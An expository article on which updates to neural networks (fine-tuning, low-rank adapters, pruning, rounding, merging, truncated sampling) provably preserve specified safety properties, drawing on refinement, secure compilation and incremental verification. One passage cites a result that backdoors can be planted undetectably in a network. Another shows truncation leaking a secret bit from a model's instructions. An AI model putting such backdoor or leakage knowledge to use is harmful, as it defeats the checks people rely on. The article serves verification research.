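# Which model updates provably preserve which safety properties

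## What it means for an update to preserve a property

A neural network is a function f^θ that maps an input x to an output, where θ is a list of p adjustable real numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, after which the same input always gives the same output (in a language model, the same probabilities for the next word). The network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

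Developers usually change θ after training. An *update* is any operation that turns one trained network into another. Fine-tuning continues training on new data, which adds a vector u to the weights, so that θ′ = θ + u. A variant that takes less compute freezes the old weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer digits to save memory. Merging combines the weights of several networks of the same shape, most simply by averaging them. Distillation trains a new, usually smaller network to imitate the old one's outputs, without reusing its weights.

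Model updates are common. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traced the parentage of models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing them, and found 243,502 fine-tuned models, 270,177 adapters, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges as of 3 February 2026. Some updated models are then updated again. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that one IBM language model had 146 derivatives over five generations, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads go to models that have been through two or more rounds of derivation.

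*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, while AI systems keep changing. Repeating the whole evaluation after each change is often impractical, according to Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, because it costs too much, takes too long, or needs data that is no longer available. A proof that an update preserves a property would make the repetition unnecessary.

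### Properties, specifications and safety

A *property* is a condition that a network either meets or fails. Formally it is a set P, the set of all networks that meet the condition. An update U *preserves* P if every network in P is still in P afterwards:

f ∈ P implies U(f) ∈ P.

The definition requires nothing if the original network lacked the property, and it allows the outputs to change. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) gives an example from ordinary software, in which a program is required to print a prime number. The original program prints 7 and the compiled one prints 11, so the output has changed but still meets the requirement.

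A *specification* is a property stated precisely enough to check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the usual form, in which the output f(x) must meet one condition for every input x that meets another. The paper's example is an aircraft collision-avoidance network that takes in distances, angles and speeds and issues one of five advisories. One of its specifications rules out the advisory "clear of conflict" whenever another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

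"Safety property" has two meanings. In program analysis, it is a condition whose every violation occurs at an identifiable point in a run and cannot be undone afterwards, as Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalised it in *Defining Liveness*. In AI, the word "safety" is much looser. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines it as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments or institutions, which no one can write down as a set of weight vectors. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most safety questions cannot be answered at the level of the model. For example, the text of a phishing email is that of an ordinary email, and the malicious content is on the web page it links to, which the model has no access to. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, but their argument seems right for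 misuse in general. It limits what any preservation theorem can guarantee, because a theorem covers only the specification somebody managed to write. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) ranks specifications by ambition, and narrow hand-written ones are fairly tractable while comprehensive ones take substantial effort to formalise.

### Five kinds of property

Cordeiro and colleagues sort properties partly by the source of the requirement, such as the geometry of the data or the engineers' knowledge of the domain. For questions of preservation, sorting them by what must be examined in a proof is more useful.

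The simplest properties list allowed outputs on given inputs, like the collision-avoidance rule above. A proof can take the inputs one at a time.

Other properties compare the outputs on different inputs. The best known is robustness, which requires that inputs within distance ε of each other give outputs within distance δ. If one of the two inputs is a fixed reference point, the property is local and similar to a list of allowed outputs. If both range over the whole input space, the property is global, and only a pair of runs can violate it. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) treats global robustness, monotonicity, one notion of fairness and bounds on the *Lipschitz constant* this way. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs, which is the smallest L such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖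 ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Stability is a property of networks whose output feeds back into their input, as in a controller. For example, repeatedly applying the map x → ax + b converges to the same point from every starting value exactly when |a| < 1. An update that moves a from 0.9 to 1.1 changes any single output only modestly, but it makes the map unstable.

Other properties set a bound on an average over a distribution of inputs, such as accuracy of at least 90%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use properties of this form. An update can preserve such a property while introducing new errors on some inputs, if it repairs enough others, so no individual case is protected. Developers can only estimate the average from a sample, so the measured figure must clear the bound by a margin. For a score between 0 and 1, 10,000 independent test cases and 99% confidence, the standard margin, given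 by Hoeffding's inequality, is about 1.5 percentage points.

The last kind of property is a fact about how the model was trained, such as that a certain person's records were not in the data or that nobody planted a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour). Two networks with identical weights can differ in such a fact, so the definition has to count the training record as part of the "network". Inspecting the weights may not help. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) cites a result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor so that no efficient test can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one.

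### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example is a linear model with two inputs. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w = (0.4, 0.3). Specification A requires a non-negative score whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Specification B requires a score of at least 0.5 at the point (1, 1).

Both properties amount to conditions on the weights. A holds exactly when both weights are non-negative. The score is w₁ at (1, 0) and w₂ at (0, 1), so a negative weight would violate A, while non-negative weights never give a negative score on non-negative inputs. B requires w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0.5. The starting network meets both conditions, since its weights are non-negative and sum to 0.7. Its Lipschitz constant is the length of the weight vector, √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5.

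Pruning sets a weight to zero, which is not negative, so it preserves A for every model that satisfies A. Pruning either weight in this example breaks B, because the sum drops to 0.4 or 0.3. Averaging two models that satisfy both properties preserves both, because the mean of two non-negative numbers is non-negative and the mean of two sums that are each at least 0.5 is at least 0.5.

A gradient step can break either property. Suppose the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.5. Training on one example at (1, 1) with label 0.4 lowers each weight by 0.15, to (0.25, 0.15), and B fails. Training instead on one example at (1, 0) with label −1 moves the weights to (−0.3, 0.3), and both A and B fail.

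The table adds rounding and a Lipschitz bound. Where an update fails to preserve a property, the entry gives a starting network that has the property and the updated network, which lacks it.

| Update | A | B | Lipschitz constant ≤ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set one weight to zero | preserves | fails: (0.4, 0.3) → (0.4, 0) | preserves |
| Round to the nearest multiple of 0.2 | preserves | fails: (0.29, 0.21) → (0.2, 0.2) | fails: (0.35, 0.35) → (0.4, 0.4) |
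| Average two networks that both have the property | preserves | preserves | preserves |
| Gradient step on arbitrary data | fails: (0.4, 0.3) → (−0.3, 0.3) | fails: (0.4, 0.3) → (0.25, 0.15) | fails: (0.4, 0.3) → (0.7, 0.3) |

### Three strengths of guarantee

"Averaging preserves B" is the strongest kind of guarantee. It holds for every averaging update to every network that has the property, so nobody needs to examine the particular update first.

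A weaker guarantee covers only updates to one particular network that are below a size calculated for that network. For w = (0.4, 0.3), the shortest path to violating a specification is to lower both weights equally until their sum reaches 0.5, a distance of 0.2/√2, or about 0.141. Every update shorter than that preserves both A and B, whatever data or algorithm produced it. This bound applies only to updates that start from w. A step of length 0.14 in that direction leaves a sum of 0.502, and a second identical step breaks B.

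Both of these are *advance guarantees*, meaning that the proof comes before the update. The third strength comes from checking a single update after it is made. Leroy describes the same choice for compilers. One can prove the compiler correct for all programs, or run an unproved compiler and have a validator compare each result with its source. He also shows that the second approach gives the strong guarantee if the validator is proved correct and the procedure falls back on the old program whenever validation fails. For networks, this means checking the new weights and keeping the old ones if the check fails. This procedure preserves the property under any fine-tuning, but it may never accept an update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note a similar degenerate case, in which an update mechanism that always does nothing satisfies their definition of safety, provided the original network was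 satisfactory.

Wurm has classified how hard these checks are in the worst case. For one fixed ReLU network, deciding whether all inputs in a region give allowed outputs is co-NP-complete: a violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. If the weights can also vary within a box, so that the question covers every update below a given size, the problem becomes ∀ℝ-complete, which is as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. It becomes harder because each layer now multiplies unknown values by unknown weights instead of by constants. Making the box very narrow does not lower the worst-case complexity. Wurm's proof requires weights shared between two connections, as in networks for images, and the question is open for networks without sharing. Sufficient conditions that are easy to check, like the distance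 0.141, can still certify many updates, though they may miss others that are safe.

### What follows from the definition

Suppose every update in a family preserves P and also preserves Q. Then the family preserves "P and Q", because a network with both properties keeps both, and it preserves "P or Q", because a network with at least one of them keeps whichever it has. The same argument works for any number of properties.

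An update that preserves a property need not preserve its negation. Pruning preserves specification A, for example, but it can turn a model that violates A into one that satisfies it. The weights (−0.1, 0.3) violate A, and pruning the first weight gives (0, 0.3), which satisfies A.

Merging needs separate treatment because it takes several networks as input. If a merge preserves P and Q individually, it still preserves "P and Q" when all the input networks have both properties. It may not preserve "P or Q", because one network may have only P and another only Q. For example, let P be w₁ ≥ 0.5 and Q be w₂ ≥ 0.5, where w₁ and w₂ are a network's weights. Averaging preserves each property, but the average of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) is (0.25, 0.25), which has neither.

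An update that preserves a strong property may not preserve every weaker one. Let C require only a non-negative score at (1, 1), which follows from A. The weights (0.5, −0.4) satisfy C with a score of 0.1, but pruning the first weight lowers the score to −0.4. A network that satisfies A before pruning still satisfies A afterwards, and therefore also C, so someone who wants C to hold after pruning can prove A for the original network instead.

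If updates U and V each preserve P, then a network in P is still in P after U, and therefore also after V. The same argument applies to chains of any length, including those in the five-generation family trees. But every update in the chain has to preserve the same property. If pruning preserves only A and the next update preserves only B, the chain is not guaranteed to preserve either.

If a family of updates can turn any network into any other, the only properties it preserves are trivial ones, which all networks have or none has. To see why, suppose the family preserves a property P and some network f has P. For any other network g, some update in the family turns f into g. That update preserves P, so g also has P.

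Fine-tuning, idealised as adding any vector u to the weights, can produce any weights. In the two-weight example this idealisation is exact, because one gradient step on an example at (1, 0) and one on an example at (0, 1), with suitably chosen labels, can reach any weights. Real fine-tuning runs for a limited time on data chosen for a purpose, and it may never come near most weight vectors. We can use these limits in a proof only if we state them as assumptions, and without any such assumption we can't prove that fine-tuning preserves any property of interest.

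Restricting updates to low rank may not help preserve a property. Low-rank adaptation, the most widely used form of adapter, adds to each weight matrix a matrix of rank at most R, the product of two thin matrices. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved that under a mild assumption, such adapters can make a fully connected ReLU network compute exactly the same function as any smaller target network if R is at least the width times the target's depth divided by the network's own depth. For a network of 16 layers and width 1,024 and a target of 4 layers, rank 256 is enough. So if some 4-layer network of that width violates a specification, some rank-256 adapter will make any 16-layer network that meets the assumption violate it too. The theorem shows that such adapters exist, but training might not find them.

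Below the threshold, some error remains. Zeng and Lee show that if both networks are linear, the best network adapted with rank R in each of L layers misses the target by the (RL + 1)-th largest singular value of the difference between the two overall matrices. With two layers, rank 1, and singular values 3, 1 and 0.2, the error is 0.2.

That gap cannot support a guarantee, because successive updates close it. Any change to a D × D matrix is a sum of at most D rank-1 matrices, so D rank-1 adapters, each folded into the weights before the next one starts, can produce any change. A property that survived every rank-1 update from every starting point would survive any change, and so would be trivial. Capping the size of each step also fails, because enough small steps can reach any weights. This is why the safe distance of 0.141 had to be specific to one network. To preserve a nontrivial property,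 a restriction must still confine the weights after any number of updates. One way is to project every proposed update back into a fixed region of weights, all proved beforehand to meet the specification. Another is to bar all later updates from the same fixed set of directions.

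## Which program transformations preserve which properties

Ordinary programs also change after someone has checked them. Programmers rewrite parts of them, and compilers translate them from the language the programmer used (the source language) into one that a machine can run (the target language). Computer scientists have classified these changes by the properties they preserve, and for many classes of property they have found the exact condition a change must meet to preserve that class.

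### Traces, safety and liveness

A *trace* is an ordered record of the inputs, outputs and other visible events in one run of a program. A program is *nondeterministic* if it can have several traces for the same input, for example because it makes random choices, or because parts of it run at the same time and their steps can happen in different orders. A program's *behaviour* is the set of all its possible traces.

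A *trace property* is a condition that each trace meets or fails on its own. Formally, it is a set π of allowed traces, and a program whose set of traces is T has the property when T ⊆ π. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that must never write to the network after reading from a file.

That rule is a *safety* property in the technical sense, because any violation shows in some finite beginning of the trace. A property is a *liveness* property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. "The program eventually stops" is an example, since a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow.

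Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property π is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S contain every trace whose finite beginnings all occur as beginnings of traces in π. This is a safety property. Let L contain every trace except those that are in S but not in π. The traces in both S and L are then exactly those in π. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning m can be continued to a trace in L. If m begins some trace in π, that trace is in L. Otherwise, no continuation of m is in S, so every continuation is in L.

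Liveness is irrelevant for a network that computes each output in a fixed number of steps, because any violation is visible once the output appears. For a language model that writes until it produces a stop symbol, "the answer eventually ends" is a liveness property, while "the answer ends within 1,000 words" is a safety property.

### Hyperproperties

Some requirements depend on several traces together. Suppose a system has two possible runs, with response times of 0.5 and 1.4 seconds, and its mean response time over all runs must not exceed 1 second. The mean is 0.95 seconds, so the system passes, but it would fail if the slow run were the only one. Confidentiality also depends on several traces, because whether a public output reveals a secret depends on what the output could have been if the secret had been different.

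Clarkson and Schneider call a set of behaviours a *hyperproperty*. A program satisfies a hyperproperty H when its behaviour is a member of H. This is like defining a property as a set of networks, except that it applies to programs and depends only on their traces. Every trace property π corresponds to a hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of π.

A *safety hyperproperty* is a property of sets of traces for which every violation shows up in a finite set of finite beginnings of traces. If k beginnings are always enough to show a violation, it is a k-safety hyperproperty. Monotonicity of a network, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output, is 2-safety because two runs are enough to refute it. Clarkson and Schneider proved that every k-safety hyperproperty of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. For a network f, the doubled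 network takes two inputs x and y and returns f(x) and f(y). The network f is monotone exactly when the doubled network's first output is at most its second whenever x ≤ y. A tool that can check whether a network's outputs are allowed for given inputs can therefore also check properties that compare two runs, but it has to check a network twice the size.

### What refinement preserves

*Refinement* replaces a program with one whose set of possible traces, T′, is a subset of the old set, T. For example, a compiler refines a program when the source language leaves the order of two operations open and the compiler picks one. Refinement preserves every trace property. If π is the set of traces a property allows and the old program satisfies the property, then T′ ⊆ T ⊆ π, so the new program satisfies it too.

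Conversely, a change that preserves every trace property of a program is a refinement. One of those properties is T itself, the set of the program's own traces. The new program must also have this property, so its set of traces T′ satisfies T′ ⊆ T. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) describes it as well known that a compiler is correct in the basic sense exactly when it preserves all trace properties. People who verify compilers prove refinement once for the transformation, so they don't have to compare each pair of programs, which no algorithm can do in general.

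Refinement is guaranteed to preserve exactly those hyperproperties that are *subset-closed*, meaning that if they allow a behaviour, they also allow every subset of it. All safety hyperproperties are subset-closed. If T′ is a subset of T and contains a set of beginnings that shows a violation, then T contains those beginnings and violates the hyperproperty too. The limit on mean response time is not subset-closed, because removing the 0.5-second run raises the mean to 1.4 seconds, which is over the limit.

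Confidentiality can fail in the same way. *Whither Specifications as Programs* (Naumann and Ngo, 2019) uses a program with a secret bit, hi, and a public bit, lo. The program leaves hi unchanged and may set lo to 0 or 1. It satisfies *possibilistic noninterference*, which means that any two starting states with the same lo have the same set of possible final values of lo. So nobody who sees only lo can rule out either value of hi. The program has eight traces, two for each starting state, and a refinement may delete any of them as long as one remains for each starting state. The table gives the possible final values of lo for the original program and two refinements.

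| Starting hi, lo | Original | Refinement that copies hi | Refinement that always gives 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |

The copying refinement reveals the secret completely, even though each of its traces was possible before. The refinement that always gives 0 reveals nothing.

The problem also arises with published software. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) examines a program in which three threads share a stack, a store that returns the most recently added item first. If every stack operation happens in a single instant, no scheduler (the component that decides which thread runs next) can force a particular public variable to equal the secret. The paper then replaces this stack with a published one that refines it but whose operations take several steps. A scheduler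 can now pause two removals halfway, wait for the secret to arrive, and resume them in whichever order makes the public variable match the secret.

*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) discusses such cases, commonly called the "refinement paradox". It suggests that "paradox" may be an overstatement, because refinement is meant to preserve what a specification describes, not every property of the specification itself. That seems right, but developers who want confidentiality still need a stricter relation between the old and new programs.

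Attiya and Enea propose "strong observational refinement", which requires every scheduler for the new version to have a counterpart for the old version that leads to the same observations. They prove that this holds exactly when there is a *forward simulation*, a rule that matches each step of the new version with steps of the old one, working from the start and without knowledge of later events. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines two conditions that together imply noninterference, and counts a refinement as security-preserving only if each condition carries over from the abstract system to the concrete one. Preservation is then true by definition, but it must still be proved that a given change meets the definition.

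### Hostile surrounding code

So far the program has run alone, but a compiled library often becomes part of a larger application that an attacker may control. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) classifies compilers by what they preserve in that setting. The surrounding code is called a context, and C[P] is the program P linked with the context C. P *robustly* satisfies a property if C[P] satisfies it for every context C. A compiler robustly preserves a property if, whenever P satisfies it in all source-language contexts, the compiled program P↓ satisfies it in all target-language contexts. The target language usually allows more operations, such as reading memory directly, so an attacker may be able to do things that no source context could.

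A direct proof that a compiler robustly preserves all trace properties would have to range over every property. Abate and colleagues replace this with an equivalent condition that mentions no properties:

For every program P, target context C_T and trace t, if C_T[P↓] can produce t, then C_S[P] can produce t for some source context C_S.

This condition is sufficient. Suppose P robustly satisfies π, and let t be any trace that P↓ produces in some target context. By the condition, P produces t in some source context. Since P satisfies π in every source context, t is in π. The condition is also necessary. Let π be the set of all traces that P can produce in any source context. P robustly satisfies this π by construction. If the compiler robustly preserves all trace properties, every trace that P↓ produces in any target context is in π, so P produces that trace in some source context.

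In effect, a proof must show that each attack on the compiled program can be turned into an attack on the original. The conditions for other classes of property have the same form but differ in how much one source context has to reproduce.

| What the compiler robustly preserves | What the source context must reproduce | What its choice may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Safety properties | one finite beginning of a trace | target context, program, that beginning |
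| All trace properties | one whole trace | target context, program, that trace |
| Subset-closed hyperproperties | all the traces, and possibly more | target context, program |
| All hyperproperties | exactly the same traces | target context, program |
| All relations between programs' behaviours | exactly the same traces, for every program | target context |

The last row covers relations between programs, such as "program A runs faster than program B on average". *Robust Hyperproperty Preservation for Secure Compilation* (Garg, Hriţcu and colleagues, 2017) conjectured that choosing the source context without looking at the program corresponds to preserving such relations, and the 2018 paper proved it.

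Each condition in the table implies those above it. Abate and colleagues construct compilers that meet one condition but not a stronger one, which shows that the reverse implications do not hold.

A compiler can robustly preserve every safety property without preserving every trace property. Suppose each context in the source language comes with a limit on the number of events, after which the run ends, and the target language has no limit. Any finite beginning of a target trace can occur in the source under a large enough limit, so the compiler robustly preserves every safety property. But all source programs stop and some compiled ones run forever, so it does not preserve termination, which is a trace property but not a safety property.

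Preserving all trace properties against hostile contexts does not guarantee preserving confidentiality. Suppose the target language lets the context read the program's private variables and the source language does not. For any single trace in which the target context prints the secret, some source context prints the same value by guessing. This satisfies the condition for trace properties, which allows a different source context for every trace. Noninterference compares two traces with different secrets, and no fixed guess is right in both. Without hostile contexts, preserving all trace properties amounts to refinement, which also preserves every subset-closed hyperproperty, including noninterference. The same paper proves that for any k, robustly preserving k-safety does not guarantee robustly preserving (k + 1)-safety.

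Preserving all hyperproperties does not guarantee that relations between programs are preserved. Suppose target contexts can read the code of the program they run with, and source contexts cannot. Take two programs that both repeat whatever number the context sends and differ only in code that never runs. In any source context, their outputs are equal. A target context can recognise which program it has and send 1 to one and 2 to the other, so their outputs differ.

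These examples also show why the classification is a partial order rather than a single scale. The compiler that removes the event limit preserves safety relations between two programs, because one sufficiently large limit covers both, but it does not preserve all trace properties. The compiler whose target contexts can read code preserves all trace properties but not safety relations between two programs.

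Much of the earlier work on secure compilation aimed at *full abstraction*. Its security-relevant half requires that if no source context can distinguish two programs, no target context can distinguish their compiled versions. Abate and colleagues show that this does not guarantee the preservation of even safety properties. Their example compiles functions that accept true or false into functions that accept any number, with 0 and 1 representing the truth values. Every compiled function outputs 42 on inputs of 3 or more, so this extra behaviour never helps to distinguish two programs. But compiling a function that always returns 0 violates the property "never output 42", which the source function robustly satisfies.

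Some different classes of property require the same condition. For example, robustly preserving all liveness hyperproperties (those that no finite set of finite beginnings can rule out) requires the same condition as robustly preserving all hyperproperties. The 2018 paper proves that a translation between two simple languages, one with type checking and one without, meets the strongest condition in the table.

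### A complete answer from logic

Refinement preserves exactly the subset-closed properties, but saying so nearly restates the question. It would be more useful to have a test that recognises a preserved property from the way it is written, and mathematical logic has a theorem that gives a test of this kind.

In logic, a *structure* is a set of elements with relations between them. For example, a graph is a structure whose elements are points and whose relation is "joined by an edge". Passing to a *substructure* means deleting some elements and keeping all the relations among the rest. A *first-order* sentence is a statement about elements that uses "and", "or", "not", "for every element" and "there is an element". It is *universal* if it has the form "for every x₁, …, x_k, …", where the part after the variables contains no "for every" or "there is".

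Passing to a substructure preserves every universal sentence, because a statement that holds for every choice of k elements still holds when there are fewer elements to choose from. Conversely, by the Łoś–Tarski theorem from the 1950s, every first-order sentence that is always preserved in this way is equivalent to a universal one.

The sentence "there is a point that lies on every edge" is not universal as written, but deleting points preserves it. If that point is kept, it still lies on every remaining edge, and deleting it removes all the edges. By the Łoś-Tarski theorem, the sentence is therefore equivalent to a universal one, such as "no three points are all joined to one another, and no two edges lack a common point". *Forbidden Induced Subgraphs and the Łoś-Tarski Theorem* (Chen and Flum, 2020) explains that, for graphs in general, a universal sentence amounts to a finite list of forbidden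 patterns.

The theorem depends on allowing infinite structures. Gurevich (2023) recounts in *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* that Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes conjectured in 1958 that it also holds when only finite structures are allowed, and that William Tait refuted the conjecture a year later. Tait's counterexample uses the fact that every finite linear order has a last element. An infinite order can lose its last element and be left without one, as when the final point is deleted from the natural numbers with one point added at the end. This cannot happen when only finite structures are allowed, so deletion then preserves more sentences than the universal ones.

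Chen and Flum proved that the Łoś-Tarski theorem fails for finite graphs too. Even when a sentence has an equivalent universal sentence on finite graphs, no algorithm can find one in every case, and no computable function of the original sentence's length bounds the length of the shortest one. Preservation theorems rarely remain true when restricted to finite structures, but this one holds for finite structures of bounded tree-width, a measure of how closely a structure resembles a tree. *A Generalization of the Łoś-Tarski Preservation Theorem* (2018) notes that a related theorem about homomorphisms, maps that keep all relations, also holds for finite structures.

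The theorem does not apply directly to neural networks, even though a network is a finite structure and removing a neuron resembles deleting an element. A specification limits the network's output, which depends on a sum over all the neurons rather than on patterns among a fixed number of them. For example, if two neurons contribute 1.0 and −0.8, the output is 0.2 and satisfies "at most 0.5", but removing the second neuron raises the output to 1.0, which violates the limit. The theorem still sets a standard for a taxonomy of updates. Ideally, the taxonomy would name a kind of update and a form of specification, then prove that the update preserves the specifications of that form and no others.

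### Refinement for deterministic networks

Refinement transfers to networks more easily, but for most networks it allows only updates that leave the function unchanged, such as reordering the neurons in a layer. A deterministic network f gives exactly one output for each input, so its behaviour is the set of pairs (x, f(x)). If an updated network g accepts the same inputs and refines f, then each pair (x, g(x)) belongs to that set. The only pair in the set with input x is (x, f(x)), so g(x) = f(x) for every x. Fine-tuning that changes even one output is therefore not a refinement, and the theorems above don't settle which properties survive it.

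Refinement becomes useful again when we start from a specification that allows several outputs for the same input. Suppose the specification S allows, for each input x between 0 and 1, any output within 0.1 of x. The networks f(x) = x and g(x) = 0.95x both refine S, although g does not refine f. Every trace property of S, such as "the output never exceeds 1.1", therefore holds for both. We still have to prove that g refines S, since the proof for f does not establish this by itself.

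Even this works poorly for properties that compare runs. The network f is monotone, but S allows an output of 0.55 for the input 0.50 and an output of 0.50 for the input 0.55, so a network can stay within S without being monotone. Naumann and Ngo describe the same difficulty for programs. They note that loose intermediate specifications are convenient in a chain of refinements, but a property like noninterference requires some determinacy, so suitable specifications may be hard to find.

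Compiler research is a better fit for updates that change outputs slightly. Abate and colleagues study compilers whose output traces differ from the source traces, for example because the compiled program can run out of memory. They define a relation between old and new traces and require every new trace to be related to some old one. If the old program satisfies a property π, the new program then satisfies the weaker property that each of its traces is related to some trace in π. To show that the new program satisfies π itself, one must first prove that the old program produces only traces whose related traces are all in π.

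Call two traces of a network related if they have the same input and their outputs differ by at most 0.1. If rounding the weights changes no output by more than 0.1, an output that was at least 0.5 before rounding is at least 0.4 afterwards. To guarantee at least 0.5 after rounding, the output must be at least 0.6 before. The method extends to subset-closed hyperproperties. For example, if the old outputs on two inputs were within 0.3 of each other, the new ones are within 0.5, because each may move by 0.1. This is a simple way to reuse a verification proof, provided someone can prove the 0.1 bound. It does not strictly preserve the property, because each update weakens the guarantee. After five such updates, an output that was at least 0.6 may be as low as 0.1.

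### Refinement for models that sample

A language model usually picks each next token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities that the network computes. The standard formula for these probabilities, the softmax, gives every token a probability above zero, so in exact arithmetic every text is possible both before and after fine-tuning. The original and fine-tuned models therefore refine each other, and the only trace properties they have are those that allow every text.

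Refinement matters once developers make some outputs impossible, for example by sampling only from the few most probable ones. The restricted model refines the original, so it preserves every trace property the original satisfied, including "never emits an output that was impossible before". It may not preserve limits on how often something happens.

Suppose a model gives a safe answer with probability 0.40, a bad answer with probability 0.32, and many other harmless answers with small probabilities that total 0.28. If a developer keeps only the top two answers, their probabilities add up to 0.72, so the developer divides each by 0.72 to make them add up to 1. This raises the safe answer's probability to about 0.56 and the bad answer's to about 0.44. The original model met a cap of 0.35 on bad answers, but the truncated model does not, even though it can't produce any answer the original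 couldn't.

If the traces record probabilities, as Clarkson and Schneider's do for probabilistic systems, the cap becomes a condition on the set of traces, but truncation is no longer a refinement. The old model's trace for the bad answer includes the probability 0.32 and the new model's includes 0.44, so the new traces are not a subset of the old ones.

Truncation can also reveal secrets, as in the example with two bits. Suppose a model's instructions contain a secret bit, and when a user asks for it, the model answers correctly with probability 0.51 and wrongly with probability 0.49. Both answers are possible whatever the secret is, so possibilistic noninterference holds. Always choosing the most probable answer is a refinement, and it reveals the secret every time. The original model already leaked a little, since a user who asked thousands of times could work out the bit from the frequencies.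 Probabilistic noninterference would have ruled out the original model, because it requires each answer to have the same probability whatever the secret is.

A cap on the rate of bad answers still holds after truncation if the original model's rate was far enough below it. If the bad answers have total probability p and the answers kept have total probability q, the new rate is at most p/q, because truncation can remove bad answers but cannot add any. With q = 0.72, a cap of 0.35 is guaranteed to hold if the old rate was at most 0.252. Longer texts require a larger margin because truncation applies at every token. If each step keeps 90% of the probability, a ten-token text that remains after truncation becomes up to (1/0.9)¹⁰, or about 2.9, times as likely.

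## Carrying a correctness proof from an old network to a new one

Fine-tuning is rarely a refinement, so the new network usually needs a new proof that it meets the specification. How the old proof works determines which parts of it, if any, can be reused.

### Proof by cases

A ReLU neuron is *active* when its input is zero or more, and it then outputs that input. Otherwise it is *inactive* and outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and the inputs that produce this pattern are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear function under such inequalities, finds the worst output for the pattern. A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so we can decide whether it meets a specification made of linear conditions by checking every pattern. However, 300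 neurons allow up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns, which is too many to check individually.

Wurm's result on worst-case difficulty implies that finding a violation is NP-hard. A small network can encode the standard NP-hard problem of finding a choice of true and false that satisfies m clauses such as "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The example clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s = a + b + (1 − c), which equals 1 if s is at least 1 and is smaller otherwise. For each variable, the network also subtracts a penalty a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The total output can reach m only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Proving "the output is always below m" amounts to proving that no choice satisfies all the clauses.

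Practical verifiers try to settle many patterns at once, using a method called *branch and bound*. They first run an *analyzer*, a fast procedure that computes a guaranteed but possibly loose bound on the output. If the bound is tight enough to prove the property, the proof is finished. If not, the verifier picks a neuron, treats "active" and "inactive" as separate cases, and runs the analyzer on each.

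For example, suppose the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) for x between −1 and 1, and the specification is that it never exceeds 0.4. A common analyzer bounds the first ReLU from above by the line (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 this gives an output bound of 0.5, which is above 0.4, although the true output there is 0. The analyzer then splits the range at 0. If x ≥ 0, both neurons are active and the output is −x. If x < 0, both are inactive and the output is 0. Neither case exceeds 0.4, so the proof takes three analyzer calls, a failed one on the full range and a successful one on each half.

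### Reusing the cases

Suppose an update changes the example to 1.1·ReLU(x) − ReLU(1.9x). We can skip the call that failed and check only the two cases. The output is −0.8x when x ≥ 0 and 0 when x < 0, so the specification still holds. If the update had instead produced 3·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), we would have found a violation in the first case, since the output at x = 1 is 1.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a tool called IVAN, which records the old proof as a *specification tree*. The root is the original problem, each branching is a split on one neuron, and each leaf is a case the analyzer proved. The splits refer only to neurons, not weights, so the tree applies to any network with the same architecture. Its leaves together cover every input, so proving them all for the new network proves the specification.

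The worked example has two inputs between 0 and 1, four ReLU neurons, and the specification that the output plus 14 is never negative. For the old network, the analyzer's first lower bound on that quantity is −7, so the verifier splits on neuron r₁. After four splits and nine analyzer calls, it has proved five leaves. Verifying the updated network from scratch would produce the same tree and take another nine calls, while starting from the old leaves takes five.

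IVAN then removes splits that helped little, scoring each by how much it improved the bound in the worse of its two cases. In the example, the split on r₁ scores low, so IVAN deletes it and keeps only the subtree below one of its two branches. The remaining splits still cover all inputs, because each one covers both possibilities for its neuron. The new tree has three leaves, and the analyzer proves all three for the updated network. If it had failed on one, IVAN would have split that leaf further, favouring neurons that had been useful in the old proof.

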